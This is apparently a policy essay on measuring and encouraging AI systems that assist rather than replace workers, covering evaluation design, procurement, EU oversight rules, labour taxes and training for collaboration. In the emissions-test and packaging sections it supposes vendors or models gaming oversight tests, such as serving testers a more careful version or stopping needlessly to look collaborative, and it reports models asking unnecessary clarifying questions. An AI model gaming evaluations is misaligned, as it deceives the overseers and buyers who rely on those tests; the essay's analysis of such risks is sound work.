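The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is preparing its own centaur evaluations but has not released any. Its design requires each evaluation to specify the participants and the training they may have, an interface that determines what they and the model can see and do, and a scoring rule that can include limits on time and computing. The lab suggests running the evaluations through paid crowd work, A/B tests inside companies, or competition platforms where teams share transcripts of their work.

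It also distinguishes tasks built for collaboration from "centaurized" ones, which are existing benchmarks adapted so that people can take part. A funder short of time should start with centaurized tasks, because the tasks and scoring methods already exist. However, many of those tasks were chosen because a model can do them alone, so people may have little to add.

Funding so far seems to come through researchers more than through contests. Andreas Haupt, who leads the project with Erik Brynjolfsson, is a fellow-in-residence at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, a company that measures how businesses use AI. His role there gives the project a route into companies, but also gives him a commercial interest in the subject.

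Schmidt Sciences also helps fund Princeton's SAgE group, which runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and studies agent reliability. The group's other funders are Coefficient Giving and three Princeton programmes, and OpenAI and Google let it use their models for free. Labs could support a shared pool of participants in the same way, by providing free access to their models. They would be supporting a test on which their models might do poorly, but free access would cost a lab much less than running the study.

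Conferences could take a cheaper step and require authors who test agents to repeat a random subset of the tasks and publish the result of every run. Four extra runs of 50 tasks with nine models would cost about $3,300 at the price Kapoor and colleagues paid per attempt. The same runs with Claude Fable 5.2 alone would cost about $5,300, so requiring authors to repeat every task would shut out small university groups.

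### What buyers want

Unger and Narayanan favour a "bottom-up, market-driven approach" to steering AI. This requires companies to find collaborative systems worth buying and developers to notice the demand. They write that a small but growing number of businesses are starting to favour collaboration after disappointing attempts at automation, though they accept that this is still a minority view.

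For now, buyers mostly want AI that replaces human work rather than assists it. In interviews for a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (2026), moving work from people to AI was the most common way companies tried to profit from AI. The Shift's *Why Companies That Choose AI Augmentation Over Automation May Win* (2026) describes an extreme case. The payments company Block laid off more than 4,000 people in February, nearly half its workforce, and its head, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

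The Belfer Center report argues that focusing too much on labour may be a mistake. It cites research in which companies that used such technology to innovate earned more than those that used it to cut costs. The difference may be partly because companies with good prospects are more likely to innovate.

A stronger argument for buyers is that a payroll budget leaves out some costs. Suppose a bookkeeping firm prepares accounts for many clubs, and its costs per set are the same as the treasurer's with Systems A and B.

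| Option | Staff and software | Damage from missed errors | Total per set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| By hand | £30.00 | £10.00 | £40.00 |
| System A, with checking | £10.80 | £5.00 | £15.80 |
| System B, without checking | £2.00 | £50.00 | £52.00 |

A manager whose bonus depends on staff costs will choose to use System B without checking its output, even though that option costs the most overall. The firm has a reason to measure verification cost if it has to pay for the damage, but if the clubs bear the damage, the firm can ignore it until they notice.

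However, this measure won't save many bookkeepers' jobs, because System A still cuts the human time per set from 60 minutes to less than 18. Buyers have good reason to ask how long a system's work takes to check, but no obvious reason to ask whether it leaves people enough to do.

### Writing checking time into a pilot

A company can measure verification cost during a trial for very little, since its staff will be checking the work anyway. The bookkeeping firm could agree with the vendor on a fee that depends on the result:

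$$\text{fee per set}=F-w\,(v-v_0)$$

Here *F* is the basic fee, *w* the cost of a minute of staff time, *v* the average checking time in the trial and *v*<sub>0</sub> the time the vendor promised. If the basic fee is £5, staff time costs 50p a minute and the vendor promised 10 minutes, the vendor gets £2 per set when checking takes 16 minutes and £7 when it takes 6.

This gives the vendor a reason to make its work easy to check. But the vendor also benefits if staff don't read the work, and the buyer benefits if they review it slowly. The two companies should therefore time a random sample of sets with reviewers who have no stake in the result, and count those times only if the reviewers also catch enough planted errors.

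If the contract requires reviewers to catch at least 80% of planted errors, catching 32 of 40 meets it on paper, but reviewers whose true catch rate is only 75% would manage that quite often. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 80%, the firm needs them to catch 37 of 40. The vendor may reasonably object that careless reviewers aren't its fault. The firm can check for this by planting similar errors in accounts prepared by hand. If the reviewers catch 90% of those and only 70% of the ones in the system's accounts, something about the system's work is making errors harder to spot.

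Timing only the check can miss larger gains. Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues argue in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) that most organizations use AI to speed up tasks inside workflows designed before it existed. The bookkeeping firm might save more time by having clubs explain unusual payments when they make them, so that nobody has to ask in January. To detect that saving, the trial should also record the total staff time from receiving the statements to signing the accounts.

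Small buyers can at least test reliability. In *Two Hours of Carbon*, paddo (2026) describes trying Gemini 4 Carbon on a production codebase with a $99.99 subscription. Carbon produced 17 clean runs out of 20, one more than its predecessor Argon, and took 30 minutes per fix. With so few runs, Carbon's true rate of clean runs could be anywhere from about 62% to 97%, so the test shows that Carbon is useful on that codebase but is too small to rank the two models.

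Larger buyers can write tests that the labs adopt. Anthropic reports results on benchmarks by Cursor, Harvey, Zapier, Databricks and Cognition, all companies that build products with AI models. These benchmarks score agents working alone, but their owners could change them to measure how well agents assist people. On Harvey's test of legal work, Fable 5.1 met 91% of the criteria, but only 19% of its documents had no faults. The median task has 56 criteria, so a typical draft probably misses about five. Harvey could time lawyers as they find and correct those five, which would produce a measure that law firms understand.

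### Who loses by going first

| Actor | Can do alone | Needs others |
|---|---|---|
| Labs | Publish pass^k, net scores and review times next to the usual results | Ship models that ask or abstain more, if rankings penalize it |
| Funders and conferences | Pay participants, offer prizes, require repeated runs | Get labs to enter their newest models |
| Buyers | Time the checking and plant errors in a trial | Hold back from cutting jobs while competitors cut them |

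A lab has little to lose by publishing stricter scores alongside its usual ones, because readers can then compare like with like. If it published only the stricter scores, its models would look weaker by comparison. For example, Fable 5.1's score of 73.1% for succeeding three times out of three looks worse than Sonnet 5's average of 74.7%, even though Fable 5.1 is ahead on both measures.

Changing the model is riskier, because asking about J. Smith's £300 counts as a failure in unattended tests. The top models' scores are close enough that such failures could change their ranking. In October, Franzen reported that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 points on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.

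Whoever runs a ranking can remove that penalty for every lab at once. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists AA-Omniscience among the ten tests in an earlier version of the index. With the 5% weight on not hallucinating, Opus 5.5 would have gained about two points and taken first place if it had cut its hallucination rate from 50% to Carbon's 11% without losing accuracy. In AA-Briefcase, which is on the same list, the agent still has nobody to ask. If Artificial Analysis added a simulated client who could answer questions, and deducted a little from the score for each question, labs would have a reason to train models to ask well, and no lab would have to do so before its competitors.

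Buyers have no such organizer. *Who's Driving your AI Transformation?* describes economic research on an "automation arms race", in which a company that cuts jobs keeps all the savings but bears only part of the loss when its former workers spend less. Suppose 20 equal companies can each save £100,000 by cutting jobs that support £150,000 of spending in their shared market. A company that cuts alone loses a twentieth of that spending, or £7,500, and comes out £92,500 ahead. If all 20 cut, each saves £100,000 but loses £150,000.

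The real loss is probably smaller, because some of the savings return as lower prices or as spending by the owners. But where the argument holds, better measurement doesn't help, because a company could know exactly what its staff add and still be unable to afford them if its competitors had laid off theirs. That is a problem to address through taxes or law rather than through a pilot contract.

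## What governments could require, buy or tax

Governments have tools that labs and private buyers lack. They can set standard methods for measuring AI, legally require human oversight, buy only systems that pass a test, and change the cost of employing people relative to running software. So far they have mostly measured what AI can do alone and how dangerous it is.

### Standards for how to measure

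The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, can't order a lab to follow its AI guidance. But a law or contract can make that guidance binding, on whoever the law covers or whoever signs the contract, by citing it. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) published a draft guide to evaluating language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the guide is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks, and that CAISI expects to write guides to other kinds of evaluation later.

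*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft says automated benchmarks work less well when a person is in the loop. The draft also asks evaluators to document whether a benchmark measures what they care about or only a proxy for it. A lab following this advice would have to describe its score for unattended task completion as a proxy whenever it used that score to show that a system helps bookkeepers.

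Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by the researchers who developed the twelve reliability metrics, objects that the draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It asks NIST to require repeated runs and to list reliability as an objective alongside capability. It also asks that published claims state whether the system is meant to be used with or without human review. Adding this statement would cost almost nothing, and it would make it harder for a vendor to sell a system for unattended use by citing a score that is only good enough for drafts a person will review.

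Higher requirements would be expensive to verify. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) estimates that autonomous agents in areas such as critical infrastructure will need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. Demonstrating a 99.999% success rate takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. The runs would cost about $550,000 at the $1.84 per attempt that Kapoor and colleagues paid, or about $8 million at the $26.54 per task reported for Claude Fable 5.2. A standard at that level would have to specify who pays for the tests, or accept records of supervised use as part of the evidence.

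NIST's second draft is closer to what supporters of assistive measures want. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened it for comment from November 24 to February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI.) How much the draft helps supporters will depend on which people evaluators study when they use it to measure uplift. Government testing tends to concentrate on misuse. For example, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks models pose in chemistry.

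The method for measuring uplift is largely the same for a pharmacist as for someone planning a poisoning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that NIST could use in both cases. The framework takes four standard kinds of validity from the social sciences, which concern whether an effect is real, whether AI caused it, whether the study measured the right thing, and whether the result holds elsewhere. It adds a fifth principle on transparency and repeatability.

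Government evaluators already run some tests with people. NIST's ARIA pilot combined feedback from human testers with notes by experts, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. In much larger research published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 models. The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The research measured persuasion instead of uplift, and a short online chat is much easier to arrange than a month of bookkeeping. But it shows that a public body can pay for human studies far larger than the ones labs have published.

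### Europe's duty to enable oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or marking exams, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for signs that it is going wrong, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

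Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates would be December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company planning around these duties should check the current legal text for the date that applies to its product.

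A system can comply with a duty to enable oversight even if the oversight doesn't work. Suppose two hiring systems each wrongly reject 50 of 1,000 applicants. Both explain their decisions, warn recruiters about automation bias and have an override button. Recruiters using the first system reverse 40 of the 50 wrong rejections, while those using the second reverse five. A regulator could argue that nobody is overseeing the second system "effectively", but only if someone has measured how many wrong rejections recruiters reverse. Article 15 requires developers to declare a system's accuracy, but that figure could be the same for both.

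The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it. Even this rule may achieve less than it seems to, because some pairs of faces would fool anyone. If each checker lets through 40% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, the two together let through 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If instead 30% of false matches would fool anyone, and each checker independently lets through one in seven of the rest, each still lets through 40% alone, but the two together let through about 31%.

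A measurement would be easiest to add through the European standards that spell out Article 14. Companies that follow an official standard are presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. A standard that required developers to plant errors and report how many of those errors trained overseers catch would therefore reach most developers without a new law. Developers could still comply another way, but they would have to make their own case that people can oversee the system.

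### Buying by results

Two parts of the UK government tested Microsoft 365 Copilot in late 2024 and published their results in 2025. The Government Digital Service ran a trial with 20,000 civil servants, who reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade also asked about time savings, and had some staff do set tasks with and without Copilot. Those with Copilot wrote summaries and emails faster and better, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity.

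Few people did the set tasks, so the results for any one task could be due to chance. But the results suggest which jobs to buy Copilot for, so they would still help a buyer more than the 26-minute figure, which depends on people's estimates of their own time.

An agency could write the same kind of test into a tender. Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, public bodies must choose the most advantageous tender according to their published criteria, even if it isn't the cheapest. A council choosing software for benefit claims could therefore announce that it will add the cost of its staff's time and of missed errors to each bid's price. In this invented example, staff time costs 50p a minute and a missed error costs £150.

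| Cost per claim | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Price of the software | £1.00 | £2.50 |
| Staff time (6 or 4 minutes) | £3.00 | £2.00 |
| Missed errors (2.0% or 1.2% of claims) | £3.00 | £1.80 |
| Total | £7.00 | £6.30 |

Bidder 2 charges two and a half times as much but would save the council £70,000 on 100,000 claims. But the council needs to know that the difference in missed errors is real. Reliably telling a 2.0% rate from a 1.2% rate takes about 3,900 claims per bidder, all with known correct answers. If the council uses old claims that it has already audited, the main cost is about £20,000 of staff time. This test is worthwhile for a contract of this size, but not for a parish council with 300 claims a year.

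Central purchasers can run such a test once for all the agencies they buy for. In the US, the General Services Administration buys for federal agencies. NIST reports that CAISI has an agreement with it to support evaluation during procurement for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to AI models. Under White House memo M-25-21, from April 2025, agencies must also test "high-impact" AI before using it and provide human oversight. An agency could do both at once by testing the system together with the staff who will oversee it.

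*Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, proposes using public purchasing to encourage developers to pursue more ambitious uses of AI. Purchasing may have limited influence, however. Governments are only some of a big lab's customers, so a tender is more likely to change the interface and instructions around a model than how the lab trains it. Public bodies also have budgets to cut, and a finance ministry may prefer the system that needs the fewest staff to save money, as a private firm might.

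### Taxing software and people more equally

Some economists argue that governments already steer technology, and in the wrong direction. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) object that governments subsidize corporations through tax breaks and interest deductions while taxing labour. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate that the US taxes labour at an effective rate of about 25% to 33%, and equipment and software at about 5% since the 2017 tax reform. In their model, moving to the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4%. A 2025 law made the full immediate deduction for equipment permanent, so the gap has probably not closed.

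Suppose these taxes add 25% to the cost of a person and 5% to the cost of software. If a task costs $100 with a person and $115 with software before tax, it costs $125 and $120.75 after tax. The employer automates the task even though the person was cheaper before tax. At these rates, software is cheaper after tax whenever its pre-tax cost is less than 19% above the person's.

Equalizing the rates would remove that distortion without anyone having to measure or classify AI systems, so developers would have no score to game. But it would mostly affect decisions between options with similar costs. For example, Agent A needs 2 minutes of a person's time per task and Assistant B needs 25. At £30 an hour, including the 25% tax, that time costs £1 and £12.50. Cutting the tax on labour to 15% would lower the costs to 92p and £11.50, and the gap would shrink from £11.50 to £10.58.

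Another problem with a tax on AI use is that it falls on both kinds of system. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a surcharge on each use of a model, collected at the point of sale. If errors cost little, the tax would have to add £11.50 more per task to the price of Agent A than to that of Assistant B before a buyer switched to B. An assistant that holds a long conversation with its user may process more text than an agent that does the job in one go, and would then be taxed more. The proposal makes more sense for its main purpose, replacing tax revenue that automation erodes.

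Subsidies could be more selective. In a 2023 policy memo, *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?*, Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson recommend equal taxes on workers and machines, public funding for research on technology that complements people, and a government team that advises public schools and health programmes on which tools to adopt. Measures of uplift and synergy could help identify which tools complement people, as the last two recommendations require. But grant applicants could gain by skewing the results, so the funding agency would have to run the AI-alone tests itself.

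Other economists doubt that steering is worth the trouble. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* calls it "both incredibly difficult and risky", and points out that nobody who reviews research grants asks how a new technology will affect the demand for labour. It gives the example of mechanical switches replacing telephone operators, when operating was one of the most common jobs for American women. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied that change and found that young women who came later mostly found other work, while many existing operators ended up in worse jobs or none. A government could have helped those operators directly without trying to steer the technology.

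*Steering Technological Progress* has an economic model in which both sides can be right. Steering is more worthwhile where the safety net works badly. It also becomes more worthwhile at first as technology lowers the value of labour, but past a certain point steering stops working well and governments should put more into redistribution. If AI does most tasks better without a person, a subsidy for involving people mainly pays for extra hours of work, and the same money would do more good if people received it as income.

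### Crash ratings and emissions tests

Car crash-test ratings are a precedent for a public score that changed a product. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, began a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models tested performed acceptably. Manufacturers then changed the structure of dozens of models, although no law required it.

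Some carmakers had strengthened only the driver's side, which was the side tested. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. The institute began rating the passenger side the next year. Developers of AI systems could respond to tests in the same way. If a public test of oversight includes only planted arithmetic errors, developers could make those errors easy to spot and leave miscategorized payments as hard to find as before. The tester should therefore change the kinds of errors from year to year.

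Crash ratings also work because buyers can see them. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) criticizes the US government for judging frontier models under a framework that almost no outsiders have read. Keeping test questions secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train on them, but the results have to be public to influence what people buy.

Car emissions tests show how a company can cheat on a test that governments require. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that detected when a car was being tested and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University who had measured exhaust on real roads reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The EU later added a road test to its laboratory test.

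An AI vendor could cheat in a similar way by giving test accounts a more careful version of its system, or more computing power. A government that chooses systems by how many errors staff catch when using them should therefore repeat the test in ordinary offices, without warning the vendor. If staff catch 36 of 40 planted errors in the official test and 24 of 40 six months later, the drop is unlikely to be luck, but the staff may have grown careless. Retesting the same staff with the version used in the official test would help show whether the drop came from them or from a change in the system.

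### What could happen in 2027

The main US commitments are voluntary. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). These first standards are due three weeks before comments close on NIST's uplift draft, so they can't rely on its final version. But when a lab publishes a study of uplift or checking time, an auditor with access to its records could still confirm, at little cost, that the lab didn't leave out other studies it ran.

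A new Congress meets in January, and a bill to require uplift measurement would still need President Trump's signature. It would also compete for attention with proposals for taxes, safety nets and bans. Brookings (2026) describes the recent rush of proposals on AI and work as "a soup, not a plan". Public purchasing looks more promising because agencies can change their own tenders without waiting for Congress.

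Critics of regulation worry that governments would write weak measures into rules that are hard to change. This is a serious risk because the measures of assistance are so new. Suppose a law had required a synergy of at least 10 points on CentaurEval's programming tasks. Copilot would have met the requirement, but a newer model that helped people far more could have failed it, and been kept off the market, because it also did well alone.

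A law can avoid most of this by requiring companies to publish results under the current version of a standard, without setting a minimum score. The standards body can then replace a bad measure without new legislation, as the insurance institute did with its crash tests. Someone also has to check whether the standard meets its goals, and NIST has published a possible approach to doing this for AI standards.

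The other common objection, that rival countries wouldn't follow, matters less than it seems for purchasing rules and duties like Article 14, because these apply to any system sold in the market, wherever the developer is based. A Chinese lab that wanted the council's contract would have its system tested with the same staff and the same planted errors.

The objection is much stronger against rules that keep a person involved in every task. In the earlier comparison of Agent A and Assistant B, such a rule added about 26 hours per 100 tasks when errors were quick to fix. At £30 an hour, that is almost £8 a task, which a foreign competitor wouldn't have to pay. A country could bear that cost in its courts or benefit offices, which don't compete abroad, but it would struggle to impose it on an export industry.

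## Finding out whether a measure changed the systems or only their presentation

Suppose several labs start publishing uplift next to their usual scores, and the uplift figures double in two years. The labs may have learned to build models that help people more. They may also have built models that are better at everything, or kept much the same models, added an "approve" button to the interface, and called them copilots.

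A measure changes capabilities if later models do better on held-out tests of assistance than their general ability would predict. A test is held out if developers used neither its tasks nor its people in training. If the model stays the same and the product around it looks more collaborative, the measure has changed only presentation. A new interface can still help people a great deal, but a rival can copy it quickly and a customer can switch it off.

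### Separating the model from its packaging

Testers can start by scoring successive models both on assisting people and on working alone. With *A*<sub>m</sub> for the uplift people get from model *m* and *g*<sub>m</sub> for its unattended score, they fit a line to the models released before the measure existed and see how far each later model lies above it:

$$e_m=A_m-(\alpha+\beta\,g_m)$$

Suppose earlier models gave people 4 more points of uplift for every 10 points they gained on unattended tasks, so *β* is 0.4. A new model gains 15 points working alone, so the line predicts 6 more points of uplift. If uplift rises by 14 points, the gain is 8 points more than predicted. Those 8 points are weak evidence that the measure had an effect if earlier models often lay that far from the line. And if new models from labs that ignored the measure also lie 6 points above the line, only about 2 of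 the 8 points are likely to be due to the measure.

Each test has to use new tasks. *CollabBench* (2026) trains a model in cooperative games with simulated teammates. It holds back 10 of its 50 household scenarios for testing but trains on all five cooking scenarios, so a higher cooking score may only show that the model has learned those five.

Next, testers swap the interfaces, giving some people the old model in the new product and others the new model in the old one. In an invented example:

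| Uplift in points | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model | 20 | 29 |
| New model | 22 | 31 |

The company can truthfully advertise a rise from 20 to 31, but 9 of the 11 points come from the interface.

Finally, testers switch on automatic approval. In a test environment where mistakes do no harm, a script accepts every suggestion and answers every question with "use your best judgment". Assistant B, from the earlier comparison of three systems, succeeded on 95 of 100 tasks with a person's help. If it succeeds on 40 with the script, the person's decisions account for the other 55 successes. If a later version succeeds on 95 with the person and 93 with the script, her decisions add only two, and the system is effectively an autonomous agent that asks for approval. This test shows which kind of system a vendor has built, whereas the earlier comparison with a fully autonomous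 system showed which kind a measure rewards. A vendor could cheat by making the model stop unnecessarily, so testers should also run the model alone with the best set-up they can find.

### Training for the team instead of the model

In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) tested whether a different objective produces a different system by training small classifiers to maximize a team's score instead of their own accuracy. The study had no human participants. A formula stood in for a person who sees the classifier's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or does the task herself.

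A correct decision earns the team 1 point, a wrong one costs *β* points (a different *β* from the slope above), and doing the task herself costs *λ* in effort. If she is right with probability *a*, she should accept the answer when the classifier's confidence is at least

$$c=a-\frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

In the main experiments, a correct answer earned the team 1 point and a mistake lost 1 point. The person working with the classifier was always right when she solved a case herself, but the effort took off half a point. She therefore accepted the classifier's answer when its confidence was 75% or above, and solved the rest herself for 0.5 points each. The classifier's accuracy on the cases she solved herself didn't affect the team's score, so it could be less accurate on those in order to do better on the cases she would accept.

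This worked on an artificial dataset but not on real data. On the artificial dataset, the classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 69%, and the team's average score rose from 0.593 to 0.654.

| Linear classifier, before and after training for the team | Accuracy | Expected team score | Actual team score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hospital deaths | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Credit risk | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |

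Training the classifiers to maximize the expected score changed them a lot, but mostly not for the better. The expected score gives credit in proportion to the confidence a classifier puts on the right answer, so it can rise when a classifier becomes more confident in answers that were already right, which doesn't improve any decision. On credit risk, the classifier learned to give low confidence to every answer. The simulated person then did all the work for 0.5 points, and the team lost what the original classifier had added. The actual score fell in all eight tests on real data, which covered four datasets and two types of classifier.

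Kulveit and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from 2019 that did involve people. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained for cooperative play scored far higher with human partners than agents trained only by playing with copies of themselves.

### Training language models to collaborate

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the idea to a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. Developers usually reward a model for its next reply, so an answer that looks finished tends to beat a question. Wu and colleagues rewarded each reply by how well the whole conversation was likely to turn out:

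$$\text{reward}(m_j)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[R^{*}(\text{history},\,m_j,\,\text{simulated future})\bigr]$$

Here *m*<sub>j</sub> is the reply, and *R*\* combines success at the user's goal, a judge model's rating of the interaction and a penalty for length. Another model played the user for a few more turns to estimate how the conversation would continue. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model assumes the user wants everything in lower case and common words removed, while the trained model asks first. The reply full of assumptions scored higher on a reward for immediate helpfulness, but the question scored higher on the reward that took later turns into account.

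Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or the trained model. They report that training raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and that people using the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those using the original model and 15.6% less than those using the instructed model, which often asked unnecessary questions. Instructions change almost only a model's presentation, so this comparison suggests that training changed something a prompt didn't. But the participants rated their own documents, and people can misjudge how much an assistant has helped them.

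A further test used questions from a different field, some of them ambiguous. The model had been trained on coding conversations and got no additional training for the test.

| | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 16% | 10% |
| Trained model | 53% | 28% |

If one question in ten is ambiguous, the original model asks for clarification about 10 times per 100 questions and the trained model about 30 times. Only about one in six of these requests is necessary for either model. That share would normally fall as a model asks more often, so the trained model did learn something about when to ask. But its users still have to answer about 25 unnecessary requests for every five useful ones.

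The simulated user may be the weak point. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model, changing only the model that simulated the user. One copy was trained with a model prompted to role-play the user, as in Wu and colleagues' work, and another with a model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. In a study, 283 participants preferred the copy trained with the role-playing model to the untrained model 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the copy trained with the more realistic simulated user to the untrained model 58% of the time.

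Results were better on an automated benchmark, where copies trained with three kinds of role-player won 55% to 61% of comparisons with the untrained model, and the copy trained with the realistic user won 68%. A developer who relied on the benchmark would have reported progress where people noticed none. Testing an assistant with a simulated user it didn't train with is an easy safeguard. Copies trained with role-players did much worse when tested with the realistic user, while the copy trained with the realistic user also did well with role-players.

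The better copy improved most at being clear, specific and neutral, and showed no significant change in numerical accuracy or code correctness. We would expect this pattern if a measure changed assistance without changing general ability. But the result comes from a model with only 3 billion parameters, and participants chose the assistant they preferred, which doesn't show that they did better work with it.

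More such gains seem possible. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) reports that models solve fewer problems in conversation with a simulated user than when they are given the problem directly, and fewer still when the user has preferences they must respect.

### Did scoring guesses change how much models guess?

These experiments show what labs could do, but there is less evidence that a published measure has changed what they actually do. The best candidate is a drop in how often models guess. Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers, on November 16, 2025. Google released Gemini 3 Flash a month later, and it still guessed freely. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* put its hallucination rate at 91%. By autumn 2026, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

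The benchmark changed in between, when version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis warns that most models' net scores fell as a result. The change probably doesn't explain the drop in guessing, because questions that a model answers correctly don't count towards its hallucination rate. Memorized questions probably don't explain it either, because across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average.

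So Google's models really do guess less, but the benchmark may not be the reason. Customers had complained about invented facts for years, and OpenAI's researchers had published their argument against rewarding guesses two months before the benchmark launched. Other labs faced the same benchmark and responded less. A year after the launch, GPT-6.2 Astra still had a rate of 59%.

Testers could look for a side effect that only the benchmark would produce. Suppose a lab's rate falls from 80% to 20% on topics the benchmark covers, but only from 80% to 70% on topics it leaves out. The benchmark probably caused most of the drop, but the lab has taught its model to be careful mainly on those topics. If the rate falls to 20% on both, users are much better off, but such a broad improvement is harder to trace to one measure because it could have many causes. To test whether the measure caused it, a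 lab could do what Suh and colleagues did and train two copies of a model that differ only in whether wrong guesses lose points.

A fall in guessing may also reflect a greater tendency to withhold doubtful answers more than a better ability to identify them. The older model may have been able to identify its doubtful answers but given them anyway because its training rewarded this. Testers can check by telling the older model to answer only when it is at least 50% confident. If it then declines the same questions as the new one, adding that instruction to the prompt would have been enough to reduce the guessing.

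### Scores that rise together

Even a real gain in assistance may not stay separate from general ability for long. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and it was nearly as high between benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) as between benchmarks of the same kind (0.79).

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the weighted sums of benchmark scores that explain the most variation between models. A single "general capability" component explains about half of that variation. If helping people depends on the same underlying ability, a lab can raise its assistive score by building a more capable model, and publishing that score would give the lab no reason to do anything else.

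Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from the calendar. A model from 2026 beats one from 2020 at almost everything, even at skills that have nothing to do with each other. Statisticians can remove the effect of release date with a partial correlation:

$$r_{xy\cdot d}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xd}\,r_{yd}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xd}^2)(1-r_{yd}^2)}}$$

where *r*<sub>xy</sub> is the correlation between two benchmarks and *r*<sub>xd</sub> and *r*<sub>yd</sub> are their correlations with date. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73 with each other and 0.7 with release date, 0.47 is left.

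A general factor survives this kind of adjustment. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a snapshot of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, four of them meant to resemble paid work. The main factor carried 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and about 60% after Zhu adjusted for release date. The four work benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own. Zhu also tried to predict each benchmark from the others, and with the methods that fitted best, several factors predicted slightly better than one. So a single number misses something, though not much. (The adjustment also removes real progress, since later models are better partly because labs have learned how to build them.)

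These analyses mostly use benchmarks that score models working without a person, so they can't show whether uplift depends on the same factor. The nearest evidence comes from Wongchamcharoen and colleagues, who found a modest correlation between how well models assist and how well they work alone, but the worker being assisted was also a model. Reliability also improves unevenly. Rabanser and colleagues found large gains in following rules and hardly any in consistency.

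Epoch AI also found a weaker second component, which it calls "Claudiness". Models that score high on it, mostly versions of Claude, are good at agentic tasks and worse at vision and mathematics. The component is only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known priorities. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, in which one ability drives every score, from a "contingent" one, in which labs have to work on each skill separately and scores rise together because customers want all of them. A measure of how well systems assist people would matter far more in the contingent world, because labs would neglect that skill unless somebody asked for it.

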